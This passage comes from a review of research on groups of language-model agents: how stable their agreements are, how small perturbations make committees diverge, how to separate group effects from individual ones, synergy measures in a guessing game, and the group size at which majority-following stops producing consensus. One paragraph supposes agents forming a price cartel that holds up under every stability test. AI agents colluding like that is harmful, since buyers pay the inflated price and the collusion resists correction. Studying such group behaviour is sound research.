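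The simulated agents were lists of numbers that moved towards the positions of similar neighbours, not language models. Khan and Dey leave real LLM debates, teams with assigned roles, and strategic or faulty agents to future work. The certificate also fails when a split is nearly permanent. In one simulation, agents gave so much weight to like-minded neighbours that no run reached agreement within 200 rounds, although the estimated factor of 0.983 implied a deadline of 175. Khan and Dey conclude that the method should issue no deadline when the factor is this close to 1.

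Even a correct certificate shows only that disagreement will fade, and a group can agree again on a different answer from the one it had before. For example, if two agents both estimate 0.4 and something pushes one of them to 0.6, averaging brings them back into agreement at 0.5 rather than 0.4.

There is evidence that small changes in input can alter the decisions of groups of real language models. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) had committees of five agents spend twenty rounds discussing policy questions with three options each. They removed all randomness, so that repeated runs were identical, and gave the committees twenty versions of each question that differed only in wording or layout. The committees' average preferences moved apart over the rounds, and their final decisions often differed. When the agents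 instead judged each question once, without discussion, the decision was often less sensitive to wording. Discussion therefore tended to enlarge existing differences. Showing agents only the last 3 arguments instead of the last 15 slowed the divergence in all four scenarios tested.

In a follow-up study, *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) made small changes to a model's internal state while it was writing. The text changed within ten tokens (words or parts of words) in 11.8 per cent of the 5,120 trials where the two likeliest next tokens were nearly tied, but it never changed in the 2,560 trials where one token was clearly the likeliest. They then let the committee continue from 15 of the altered texts, and 3 ended in a different decision. This shows that changing a few words can change the committee's decision, but not how often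 it would, because the researchers selected the cases and used a small, older model.

The experiments show that small differences can lead a discussion to different conclusions. Neither experiment disturbed a committee that had already settled, so they leave open whether a group would return to its conclusion after being disturbed.

### The pattern survives random error

A group that recovers from one disturbance may still break down if disturbances keep coming. Suppose ten agents share a file and must all follow the same locking rule. If each complies in a given round with probability 0.9, independently of the others, all ten comply in 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, of rounds. At 0.99 the figure rises to 90 per cent, but the chance that all ten comply in every one of twenty rounds is 13 per cent. With a hundred agents at 0.99, all comply in 37 per cent of rounds.

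Adding agents makes coordination more fragile here because a single failure spoils it. If any eight of the ten agents are enough, and each has a reliability of 0.9, the group succeeds 93 per cent of the time. *ResMAS* (2026) studies groups that discuss a question for several rounds and then combine all the members' answers. It finds that resilience, the ability to keep functioning under disturbance, generally rises with the number of agents and of links between them. Whether a larger group copes better with error therefore depends on how many members can fail without the task failing.

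How agents react to an error also matters. In the ten-agent stag hunt, stag pays only if everyone chooses it. Suppose each agent makes its best reply to what the others did in the previous round, but picks the wrong option 1 per cent of the time. If all ten are hunting stag, a single slip makes the other nine switch to hare, and the tenth soon follows. The first slip comes after about ten rounds on average. Returning to joint stag would require all ten to choose stag by mistake in the same round, which has a probability of 1 in 10²⁰. Joint stag and joint hare are both equilibria, but only joint hare lasts when agents make errors. Joint stag would last much longer if agents kept choosing stag after a single slip.

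These figures assume that errors are independent and equally likely for every agent. If nine agents always comply and the tenth never does, average compliance is still 0.9, but the group never succeeds at a task that needs all ten. *MeshHeal* (2026) addresses this kind of persistent failure in decentralised networks of LLM agents, where a member can keep running while its work stays poor. Peer review and repeated attempts may save a single task, but they don't identify an agent that keeps failing, so it goes on taking part. If the others stop sending it work, they get no new evidence of whether it has recovered. A long test should therefore record which agent failed as well as how often the group did.

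### The pattern survives a change of members, models or size

A group can also change because someone replaces an agent, upgrades a model or adds members. A coding team's division of work might depend on one agent's memory of who owns which file, and break down when an agent with an empty memory replaces that one. A committed minority may overturn a convention that survives ordinary newcomers. A small group that agrees easily may also stop reaching agreement once it grows large enough.

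Most of this evidence compares groups that differed from the start. In Guo and colleagues' study, groups of four agents ended 82.3 per cent of the time in a division they said they were content with, while groups of ten did so 57.2 per cent of the time. In *Many Minds, One Path*, Yu, Liu and colleagues had agents propose plans and vote on them in simulated traffic, power-grid and robot-walking tasks. They report that the method still worked with different numbers of agents and different models.

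Shimao and colleagues also compared committees of different make-up on commercial services. Repeated runs with identical prompts diverged even with the randomness setting at zero. In the scenario they examined most closely, the estimated growth rates imply that the distance between runs grew about 1.5-fold from round 3 to round 20 when all five agents used the same model and had no assigned roles. With a mix of models and no roles, it grew about fivefold. Assigning roles increased the growth to about 2.5-fold in the single-model committee but reduced it to about 2.4-fold in the mixed one, so more variety does not always make a committee less stable.

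The largest comparison of this kind, *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026), simulated a town economy modelled on a district of Pokhara, Nepal, in which 100 LLM agents worked shifts, ran businesses and bought food. Replacing the Qwen model behind every agent with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b changed all the outcomes the researchers compared. Median wealth fell by 22.9 per cent, and 62 per cent more agents moved between wealth groups. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy, though six pairs of runs were too few to rule one out. Part of the difference between the models may be technical, since gpt-oss-20b needed different settings and more than twice as many of its economic actions failed.

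These comparisons show whether a result carries over to another group, but not whether an established pattern survives when members change, because no agent arrived or left while the pattern was in place. Testing this would require replacing a running group's members one at a time, leaving its files and messages intact, until none of the original agents remain.

### The group adjusts when circumstances change

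Sometimes a pattern ought to change. In the earlier example, ten agents all use the fast machine and wait 10 minutes each, because the slow one takes 12. If an upgrade cuts the slow machine's time to 6 minutes, any agent could save 4 minutes by switching. Once four have switched, six jobs remain on the fast machine, so everyone waits 6 minutes and nobody gains by moving again. If all ten agents stay on the fast machine after the upgrade, the pattern has persisted but the group has failed to adjust.

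Regmi and colleagues tested how their town responded to demand by comparing two-week runs in which 0.5 tourists arrived per hour with runs in which 6 did. Business revenue was 4.62 times as high with more tourists, because 1.5 times as many businesses made sales and each of those took in about three times as much. Total wages were only 1.03 times as high, a difference that could easily be chance, so wages were 20 per cent of revenue with more tourists and 90 per cent with fewer. Owners changed the price of about 0.3 per cent of the 3,981 menu items at either arrival rate.

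Money given directly to agents hardly circulated either. The researchers gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents, who still held 96.7 per cent of it 311 simulated hours later. By two estimates, they spent 3 to 4 per cent of the money, while people typically spend 20 to 50 per cent of a windfall.

It is hard to say how much of this is a failure of the agents. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that prices were sticky partly by design, and owners used the price-setting tool only about 18 times in a run of some 28,000 actions. They did not test whether reminding owners that they could raise wages would change their behaviour. An owner who can fill every shift at the old wage has no obvious reason to pay more. The evidence of a failure to adjust is clearer for invitations to talk. Most of these failed because of a limit on simultaneous conversations, and the agents kept sending them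 despite thousands of readable error messages.

The length of the test matters too. The demand comparison used separate runs with steadily low or high arrivals, so it can't show how quickly the town would respond to a sudden change, and wages might have changed if the runs had lasted longer than two weeks. The agents' ranking by wealth did change, but slowly. The correlation between the first and last rankings was 0.96 after two weeks, 0.83 after twelve, and 0.75 in the only run that lasted twenty-six, so a two-week study would have made the ranking look almost fixed.

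A group that adjusts well must also ignore changes that don't matter. The committees in Shimao and colleagues' study should have reached the same decision however the question was worded, but a committee that ignored a change in the budget would be just as faulty. A test of adjustment therefore needs both relevant and irrelevant changes, and experimenters must decide in advance which changes should affect the group's decision.

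### How often researchers test stability

*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys the use of language models in engineered networks such as robot teams, vehicles and power grids. It reports that the work it reviewed "almost never certifies" that agreement between the parts survives when a language model changes their roles or connections. Of the three kinds of system it covers, multi-agent networks use language models most heavily and have the least analysis of stability. By analysis, Du and Chan mean a mathematical guarantee, so experiments like those above would not qualify. They give no count and do not claim to cover the literature exhaustively. Yu and colleagues also call long-term stability underexplored.

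Stability is hard to guarantee for language-model agents because the usual proofs in control engineering assume that errors stay within a known limit. Du and Chan point out that nobody can yet state such a limit for language models in general. They recommend that the model only propose goals or settings, and that a conventional controller with proven behaviour carry them out. This works for a drone, where a filter can prevent a collision, but there is no comparable filter for a bad division of work in a codebase.

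### Why a stable pattern may be a bad one

None of the five tests measures whether the pattern is worth keeping. In one of Khan and Dey's simulations, groups debated questions with four possible answers. All 60 test debates had a fixed majority answer by the deadline, but the majority was right in only 67 per cent of them. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, groups of only Claude agents were the most stable, at 81.2 per cent, with an accuracy of 0.74. Groups that mixed three models were less stable, at 73.2 per cent, but more accurate, at 0.81.

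A price cartel could pass all five tests. Its members may lose by undercutting one another, return to the high price after a mistake, get new sellers to charge it too, and adjust it when costs change. Each of these properties makes the cartel worse for buyers.

Stability also makes a bad pattern harder to correct. When ten agents have settled on hare, an agent that tries stag alone gets nothing, and the others have no reason to follow. Improving the individual agent's reasoning doesn't help, because hare is already its best reply. Someone has to change all ten agents' expectations at once, for instance with an instruction that every agent receives and knows the others have received.

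## How to tell a group effect from a sum of individual effects

When ten agents all hunt hare, they may have influenced one another, or each may have preferred hare from the start. To change the outcome, the developer has to alter what the agents see of one another in the first case and how each agent decides in the second. A group effect is a behaviour that arises from interaction and that nobody could predict by adding up what the agents do when tested alone. To demonstrate one, researchers have to find out what the same agents would have done without interacting.

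Researchers can sometimes identify a group effect by calculating how often independent agents would produce the same result. Suppose an agent choosing alone between two file names picks the first 60 per cent of the time. If ten such agents chose independently, all ten would agree in 0.6¹⁰ + 0.4¹⁰, or 0.6 per cent, of groups. If half of the real groups agree unanimously, interaction is the likely cause. But the calculation fails if the 60 per cent reflects differences in wording between tests, because ten agents reading the same wording would then tend to agree without interacting. Most tasks have no such formula, so researchers have to run comparison groups.

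### Four formations

*Worse Together* compares a coordinator, a silent team and a peer-to-peer team. In two of its four settings, it adds a solo agent that serves one user with no rivals. In one scenario, 92 computing jobs share an overnight budget that can't cover them all. The solo agent's user owns all 92 jobs, which are otherwise divided among four users. The coordinator gets all four users' requests in one message, while each team agent gets only its own user's request.

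| Comparison | What changes |
|---|---|
| **Solo agent and coordinator** | One agent does the same work for several users instead of one |
| **Coordinator and silent team** | Several agents, each with one user's request, replace one agent that has them all |
| **Silent team and peer-to-peer team** | The agents can message one another |

If the solo agent does well and the coordinator does badly, the difficulty comes from serving several people, not from splitting the work among agents. A difference between the coordinator and the silent team is harder to interpret because the team splits both the decisions and the information. Separating these two effects would require another condition, in which every agent reads all the requests but still acts only for its own user. The instructions also differ, since the coordinator's message ends with "Do your best for everyone", which no team agent is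 told.

The last comparison is the cleanest, but it isolates only the effect of messages, because agents in the silent team can still interact in other ways. They see a dashboard of everyone's jobs and can cancel any of them, and in a clinic setting they share patient notes. A silent team can therefore have group effects of its own. A baseline without interaction would require agents that can't observe one another's actions at all.

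### Equal budgets

A team usually reads and writes more text than a single agent, so it may do better just because it does more work. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, Xu, Koesdwiady and colleagues (2026) tested this on teams whose agents all ran on the same model and differed only in their instructions, tools and place in the sequence. They had one agent play every role in turn within a single conversation, with the program adding each role's instructions when its turn came.

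On DROP, a test of questions about short passages, the scores with GPT-4o mini were:

| Method | Score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| One direct answer | 66.2 |
| One answer with step-by-step reasoning | 78.9 |
| Team workflow, one agent playing every role | 81.1 |
| Team workflow, separate agents | 83.1 |

The team scores 16.9 points higher than one direct answer. A single agent following the same procedure scores 14.9 points higher, so having separate agents accounts for at most 2 points of the team's gain.

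AFlow, a program that designs workflows automatically, produced the workflow in this example. With AFlow's designs, the single agent scored 0.7 to 3.7 points below the team on four of six benchmarks. With designs from OneFlow, a program by Xu and colleagues that favours fewer agents with longer instructions, the single agent equalled or slightly beat the team on all six. One agent therefore often matches a team of copies, but not always.

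Xu and colleagues also prove that the match is exact under three conditions. Tools must return the same output for the same input, the choice of the next role must depend only on the visible record, and the model must pick its words deterministically or with the same random numbers in both arrangements. The model then reads the same text at every step, so it writes the same reply. The proof assumes that each role reads the whole record, so it covers agents that work in sequence from a shared log but not a decentralised group whose members hold private information.

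How the single agent uses its token budget matters as much as the budget's size. On a set of programming problems, Qwen-3 8B solved 83.5 per cent with one step-by-step answer that averaged 74 tokens. Sampling five answers and combining them took 502 tokens and solved 83.7 per cent. A team of agents running the AFlow workflow wrote 1,753 tokens and solved 86.8 per cent, but one agent running the same workflow wrote 1,739 tokens and solved 90.5 per cent, so the team's higher score is not evidence that teamwork helped. A fair single-agent control should therefore use the team's procedure as well as its budget.

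Researchers also have to say which budget they matched. The single agent in that test wrote about as much as the team and took about as long (53.5 seconds against 55.0), but it read 42 per cent more text because its conversation kept growing. The extra reading added little time because the software stores its results for text it has already processed.

*Worse Together* set no token limit for its agents, so its formations were not matched on token use. In one run through the benchmark's 74 scenarios, a peer-to-peer team of Claude Opus 5 agents uses about 3.4 billion of the 5.4 billion tokens used by all the formations together. The peer-to-peer teams generally did worse than the coordinator despite using more tokens, so the mismatch can't explain the gap. The mismatch would be a serious flaw if the teams had done better.

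### Group size, repeated runs and mixed models

Running the same task with groups of different sizes lets researchers compare the results with a prediction at each size. By the jury theorem, for example, a majority vote should become more accurate as the group grows if the agents are independent and each is right more often than not. If accuracy falls instead, the agents either influence one another or share the same errors. Repeating the runs at the same sizes without contact between agents shows which explanation is correct.

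Each group counts as one observation, however many messages its members exchange. If an effect appears in 10 of 20 groups, its true rate could plausibly be from 30 to 70 per cent. If it appears in 100 of 200, the range narrows to 43 to 57 per cent. Failed runs can also distort a comparison, because a team makes more calls to the model than a single agent does and so has more chances to hit a technical error. In the computing setting of *Worse Together*, such errors removed 86 of 500 peer-to-peer runs with Claude Sonnet 5, but only 3 of 500 solo runs.

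Mixing models tests whether a result depends on the agents being copies of one model. The mixed team should be compared with the best single-model team, not with the single-model average. Xu and colleagues combined GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku in workflows that AFlow designed. On DROP, the mixed team scored 85.5, above every GPT-4o mini team but below the best Haiku team, which scored 87.5. It beat the best single-model team on only two of the six benchmarks, by at most 0.4 points. This pilot used one automatic designer, so a better mixture may exist.

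### A game in which identical agents get stuck

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looks for signs of coordination in the record of the agents' actions, whereas the comparisons above are all based on the group's results. His agents play a number-guessing game earlier used in research with people. Each agent proposes a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, see one another's guesses or find out how many they are. After each round, they all learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

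One agent playing alone can find the number by always guessing the middle of the remaining range. Three agents that all do this with a target of 20 get stuck:

| Round | Each agent's guess | Total | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 75 | too high |
| 2 | 12 | 36 | too high |
| 3 | 6 | 18 | too low |
| 4 | 9 | 27 | too high |
| 5 | 7 | 21 | too high |
| 6 | 6 | 18 | too low |

From here, if all three agents make the same guess, their total can only swing between 18 and 21. To reach 20, two must guess 7 and the third must guess 6, but they cannot arrange who does which. In preliminary runs with 3 to 15 GPT-4.1 agents, each additional member lowered the odds of success by about 8 per cent.

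To compare agents across games, Riedl subtracts an equal share of the target from each guess. With a target of 20 and three agents, the equal share is 6.67, so a guess of 7 becomes +0.33 and a guess of 6 becomes −0.67. This gives each agent one deviation per round, and the agents' deviations in a round add up to the group's error. Because the games are short, he reduces each deviation to "high" or "low" before looking for patterns.

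### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

The mutual information between X and Y is zero if they are independent, and one bit if knowing X only answers a yes-or-no question about Y whose two answers were equally likely. Riedl measures it across time, as the information that the agents' guesses in one round give about the next round.

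Two agents can provide this information in different ways. If either of them alone would reveal it, it is redundant. If only one of them provides it, it is unique to that agent. If it appears only when we look at both together, it is synergistic. The total is the sum of the parts:

I(A and B; future) = unique to A + unique to B + redundant + synergistic

The standard example of pure synergy is exclusive-or, a rule whose output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A staircase light with a switch at each end works this way:

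| Switch A | Switch B | Light |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If all four rows are equally likely, the light is on half the time whichever way switch A is set, so A alone gives no information about the light, and neither does B. In the formula, each combination of A and the light has a probability of 1/4, which equals 1/2 × 1/2, so each term contains log₂ 1, which is 0. Together, the two switches determine whether the light is on. Each row contributes 1/4 × log₂ [(1/4) / (1/4 × 1/2)], or 1/4, and the four rows add up to one bit, all of it synergistic.

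Riedl applies this idea in three tests:

- Pair synergy: how much synergistic information two agents' current guesses give about their joint next guesses. The group's score is the median over all pairs.
- Whole against parts: how well the group's current error predicts its next error, minus the sum of how well each agent's guess predicts it. Redundancy lowers this score. If ten agents all carry the same 0.2 bits, the test subtracts 2 bits.
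- Groups of three: how much three agents' guesses together reveal about the group's next error, and how much of that the best pair among them would miss.

### Shuffled data as a baseline

Short records seem to contain information even when there is none. If two agents chose "high" or "low" at random for fifteen rounds, their choices would appear to give about half a bit of information about their joint next choices, because random data contain coincidences. Riedl uses estimation methods that reduce this bias and compares each score with scores from shuffled copies of the same game.

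One kind of shuffle swaps the guesses among the agents within each round. Each round's total stays the same, but no agent keeps a consistent role, so if the score drops, it depended on which agent did what. Another kind cuts the game into two-round blocks and reorders them for all agents at once, which destroys any pattern that develops over more than two rounds. Riedl then subtracts the median score of 200 shuffled copies from the real score. If the difference is reliably above zero, the game contains structure that the shuffling destroyed.

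### Three prompts, one success rate

In the main experiment, Riedl ran 200 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the middle of the range. The persona prompt also gave each agent a name, a job and a personality. The third prompt kept the personas and told agents to think about what others might guess, what roles they might be playing, and how to complement them.

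| | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Groups with significant pair synergy** | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| **Three agents together predict the group's next error** | No (*p* = 0.97) | No (*p* = 0.85) | Yes (*p* < 0.001) |

Agents also differed from one another more consistently when they had personas, and most consistently with the third prompt. Riedl concludes that this prompt turns a collection of agents into an integrated group, whose members take different roles but pursue the same goal. But the group's error could be predicted no better from three agents than from the best pair among them, so the coordination he found was within pairs.

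This conclusion warrants caution because the third prompt asked the agents to complement one another. Their complementary behaviour shows that they followed this instruction, but not that roles emerged unprompted. Pair synergy was also significant in fewer groups under this prompt than under the others, and the success rate did not differ significantly between the three conditions.

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. The percentages of groups that found the target were:

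| Model | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 11 | 14 | 5.5 |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 53 | 59 | 61 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 60 | 75 | 71 |
| **Qwen3** | 51 | 71 | 58 |

Groups of Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, mostly swung between guessing too high and too low until the game ended, and thinking about the other agents didn't help them. Qwen3 agents noticed that the feedback contradicted their own search, tried to work out what the others were doing, and kept reconsidering without answering. Riedl added a line telling them to repeat their last guess if they noticed themselves reconsidering it more than once, so the Qwen3 results come from a slightly different prompt.

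### How much depends on the estimator

The evidence for synergy depends on how it is calculated. In the whole-against-parts test, only about 3.5 per cent of the GPT-4.1 groups showed significant synergy at the 5 per cent level when tested individually, which is no more than expected by chance. The result is significant only when Riedl pools all the groups. For pair synergy, a more conservative method cut the share of significant groups from 32 to 20 per cent.

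The choice of baseline can reverse the ranking of the prompts. Riedl repeated the pair test with guesses sorted into three levels instead of two. When he removed each agent's steady trend over time, the plain and persona groups showed synergy, but the groups told to think about others did not (*p* = 0.99). When he instead removed the behaviour expected if all agents searched mechanically, only the groups told to think about others showed synergy (*p* = 0.025).

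Riedl prefers the second version because it excludes patterns that arise without coordination. The reason is sensible, but the *p*-value is modest and comes from one of many analyses. The finding that the groups' records contain some structure beyond chance is better supported than any ranking of the three prompts.

### The same game with human players for comparison

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) directly compares language models with people. It uses records of 18 human sessions with 2 to 17 players each, and matches them with groups of LLM agents of the same sizes and with the same targets. Each session had ten games of up to fifteen rounds. In half of the games, players learned only the direction of the error, and in the other half they also learned its size. Unlike Riedl's agents, these agents knew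 who else was playing.

The table shows the percentage of games solved when the models reasoned step by step. In each cell, the first figure is for games that revealed the size of the error, and the second for games that revealed only its direction.

| | 2–3 players | 4–7 players | 10–17 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 98 / 86 | 64 / 48 | 50 / 35 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 98 / 100 | 80 / 100 | 30 / 45 |
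| **DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus** | 100 / 95 | 72 / 56 | 45 / 30 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 77 / 89 | 12 / 56 | 0 / 10 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 48 / 95 | 4 / 76 | 5 / 15 |

Maini and colleagues conclude that LLM groups generally did worse than people, especially in large groups and when they knew the size of the error. The table supports this for Gemini and Llama, but the DeepSeek models often matched or beat people. When told only the direction of the error, every model solved more games than people did in small and medium groups. More information often made the models do worse, although it helped people.

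The agents' reactions suggest why. Maini and colleagues measured how far a group's total moved in response to its last error, with −1 meaning that the move exactly cancelled the error. Groups of people averaged −0.77 and groups of models −1.39. After overshooting by 30, a typical human group would come down by 23 and still be 7 too high, while a typical LLM group would come down by 42 and be 12 too low. An agent playing alone should cancel the whole error, but if five agents each do so, the group moves five times as far as it should. A test of a single agent would therefore score this reaction as correct, even though it makes a group swing.

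Some people helped solve this problem by keeping the same number for the whole game, which left fewer players to coordinate. In the games that revealed the size of the error, 4 per cent of players did this in small groups, 12 per cent in medium groups and 19 per cent in large groups. No LLM agent did. People also got faster over successive games, while the models mostly didn't.

To test whether constant switching contributes to failure, Maini and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B with rewards for keeping its previous guess when it gave a coherent reason. During training, the share of guesses that agents kept rose from nearly zero to nearly 100 per cent. Groups of agents from the middle of training often solved the most games, since the total swings if every agent changes its guess and the error never shrinks if none does. This experiment gives stronger evidence about causes than a correlation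 in recorded games, though each version of the model played only a few games.

Telling agents to differ didn't have the same benefit. In small groups, a prompt asking each agent to develop a consistent and distinctive role, along with a report of the group's total, increased the average number of rounds in five of six comparisons. Mixing Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek-V3 made the agents more varied but didn't help. Small mixed groups solved 14 per cent of the games in which agents were told the size of the error, a smaller share than small groups of any one of the three models. This is a group effect in the strict sense, because any average of the single-model results would have been higher.

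### Synergy is neither success nor intention

A group's record can show synergy even when the group fails. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents showed signs of pair synergy, and the agents differed reliably from one another in at least 80 per cent of the groups, but most groups failed. Agents can complement each other in ways that keep the total swinging as well as in ways that bring it to the target.

The link between synergy and success is hard to measure because a game ends when the group wins. Failing groups play longer and so have more time to develop patterns, which can make synergy look like a cause of failure. Riedl therefore used only the first ten rounds and adjusted for the 23 per cent of groups that had finished by then. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but their combination did (*p* = 0.014). A separate estimate of whether the third prompt improved success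 by raising synergy was just short of statistical significance. Riedl takes these results to mean that groups need both different roles and a common aim. This interpretation fits the game well, but he has tested it on only one game.

Synergy also doesn't show that agents intend to cooperate or understand one another. The two staircase switches have a full bit of synergy, though they do neither. Riedl points out that such structure also arises in very simple systems and implies neither sophisticated thought nor consciousness. Some of his agents wrote about what the others might guess, but they had been told to, and the reasons they wrote may not be what determined their guesses.

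Pair synergy also misses patterns that involve three or more agents at once, and all the measures need a series of comparable numbers, which a guessing game provides but a shared codebase usually doesn't. Riedl doesn't claim that a team beats a single agent, and this game couldn't show that, because one agent choosing the whole total could simply search for the right one. To test whether agents adjust to one another, an experimenter could replace one of them with a script that always guesses too high and see whether the others lower their guesses to compensate.

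## How agents without a leader reach and keep agreement

A team of coding agents may need one name for a shared folder, and any name will do as long as everyone uses it. Without a leader to pick one, the agents can still agree if each tends to adopt the name most of the others have chosen. In *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (*Science Advances*, 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia measured how strong this tendency is in language models and how large a group it can bring to agreement.

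### Two meaningless options

The experiment removes most other reasons to agree. An earlier version of the paper, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), describes the procedure:

1. Half the agents start with the option "k" and half with "z".
2. A program picks one agent at random and shows it a list of all the other agents, under random names, with the option each currently supports. The agent's own option isn't on the list.
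3. The agent replies with the option it wants to support.
4. The program repeats this until everyone agrees or time runs out. One round has as many turns as there are agents, so each agent gets one turn per round on average.

The agents remember nothing between turns, and the prompt contains no instruction to agree and no reward for agreeing. It does call the other agents "your friends", which may be a slight nudge. The options are letters because models are strongly biased towards "yes" over "no", and the program swaps the letters at random to cancel any remaining bias. The experiment therefore measures whether a group agrees, not which option it would favour.

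In groups of 50, agents running on Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo became unanimous within ten rounds in all twenty runs, while those running on Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Agents running on Llama 3 70B moved clearly towards agreement but didn't become unanimous within the ten rounds.

If fifty agents each chose between two letters by coin toss, they would all agree about once in 560 trillion attempts, so the agreement comes from interaction. A developer could still predict it by testing one agent, provided the test involves showing that agent made-up lists of what others have chosen rather than just asking it to pick a letter.

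### The majority force

Let *m* be the lead of one option, meaning the number of agents who support it minus the number who support the other, divided by the size of the group. If 50 agents split 30 to 20, *m* is 0.2. De Marzo and colleagues found that the chance of an agent choosing the first option closely follows

P(*m*) = ½ [tanh(β*m*) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through zero. The number β is the majority force. At β = 0 the agent ignores the list and picks at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably it joins the majority. The rule fitted nine of the ten models at a group size of 50. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tended to go against small majorities.

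A majority grows only if agents join it more often than its present share of the group. In the 30–20 split, the majority has 60 per cent. With β = 1.5, an agent joins it 65 per cent of the time, so it grows. With β = 0.8, an agent joins it 58 per cent of the time, so it shrinks. In general, if agents see a lead of *m*, the lead their choices produce is on average P(*m*) − [1 − P(*m*)], which equals tanh(β*m*). The group settles where the two are the same:

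*m* = tanh(β*m*)

At β = 0.8, only *m* = 0 solves this equation, so every lead fades and the group stays split. At β = 1.5, *m* = 0 is still a solution, but even the smallest lead grows to about 0.86, at which point 93 per cent of the agents support one option. The change happens at β = 1 because tanh(β*m*) is close to β*m* when the lead is small. The same equation describes a simple magnet in which every atom tends to line up with all the others, so physicists had already worked out most of its consequences.

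| β | Lead at which the group settles | Average dissenters among 50 agents | Average dissenters among 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 25 | 500 |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 3.5 | 71 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 1.1 | 21 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| 3.5 | 0.998 | 0.05 | 0.9 |

### Why there is a largest size for consensus

As the table shows, a majority force that makes 50 agents nearly unanimous leaves a steady trickle of dissenters among 1,000. When almost everyone agrees, each agent still picks the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of *N* agents has about *N*e^(−2β) dissenters on average. This number is below one only if

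β > ½ ln *N*

which is the threshold De Marzo and colleagues derive from the size of the group's random fluctuations. It is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Above the threshold, the time a group needs to become unanimous grows only with the logarithm of its size. Below it, the time grows exponentially, and a large group will in practice never get there.

Larger groups need a stronger majority force to reach consensus, but in most of the models tested, this force weakens as the list of other agents gets longer. A group can reliably reach consensus only up to the size at which the force falls to the minimum that size requires.

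| Model | Largest size for consensus | β needed at that size |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3 70B** | about 30 | 1.7 |
| **GPT-4o** | about 80 | 2.2 |
| **GPT-4 Turbo** | about 1,000 | 3.5 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | not reached at 1,000 | – |

To show the effect of the limit, De Marzo and colleagues started with a group of 150 Llama 3 70B agents. Whenever a group failed to agree within ten rounds, they split it by opinion and let each part start again. The groups kept splitting until they were small enough to agree twice in a row. One group of 25 agents, just under the estimated limit, agreed quickly.

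The largest figures rest on little data, because the researchers checked how long GPT-4 Turbo groups took to agree in only three runs of 500 agents and one of 1,000. The limits also apply only to unanimity. A thousand agents with a majority force of 2 would almost never be unanimous, but about 98 per cent of them would agree at any moment. That is enough agreement to make a name popular, but not to keep a software build working if one agent using the wrong file format breaks it.

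The limit rose with the models' scores on a general-knowledge exam, and for the best models it exceeded the 200 or so relationships a person can supposedly maintain. The comparison with people is weak because, as Öz points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (2026), people coordinate through relationships, language, institutions and shared goals, while these agents only saw lists of choices.

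### Whether agents lose count or stop following

The majority force might weaken because a model can't tell which option leads in a long list. To check this, De Marzo and colleagues gave the models bare sequences of letters and asked which letter was more common. On sequences of 501 letters, with splits ranging from 40–60 to 60–40, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80 per cent of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 75 per cent. Yet GPT-4 Turbo followed majorities in large groups, while GPT-3.5 Turbo did not follow them even in small ones. They conclude that the effect comes from the prompt's social framing, not just from poor counting.

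*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) comes to a different conclusion after fitting β for six models with the same prompt. Agents always followed a majority of 75 to 25 per cent, whatever the group's size. Only weak majorities had less effect as the list grew, which suggests that the agents failed to detect them. The two results are compatible, because a model that can count letters when asked to may not do so when asked only which option it supports. An experiment could test this by replacing the list with a total, such as "520 of 1,000 support k", and checking whether the limit disappears.

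If agents always follow a clear majority, the limit applies only to groups that start evenly split, as all of these did. A large group that starts with a clear majority would become unanimous, so a developer could get one to agree by starting most of its agents on the same option.

The limits also depend on the prompt's wording. Llama 3 70B behaved very differently under two of five wordings, and the tanh rule no longer described its behaviour well. Its limit of 30 is therefore specific to the prompt as well as the model.

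### Newer models

The ten models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may have no such limit at practical sizes. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the procedure with nine models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and two sizes of Qwen3. They replaced the letters with a hundred pairs of meaningful positions, such as cats and dogs, or renewable energy and fossil fuels. The same S-shaped rule fitted almost all of them once it included a term *h* for the model's own preference:

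P(*m*) = ½ {tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + 1}

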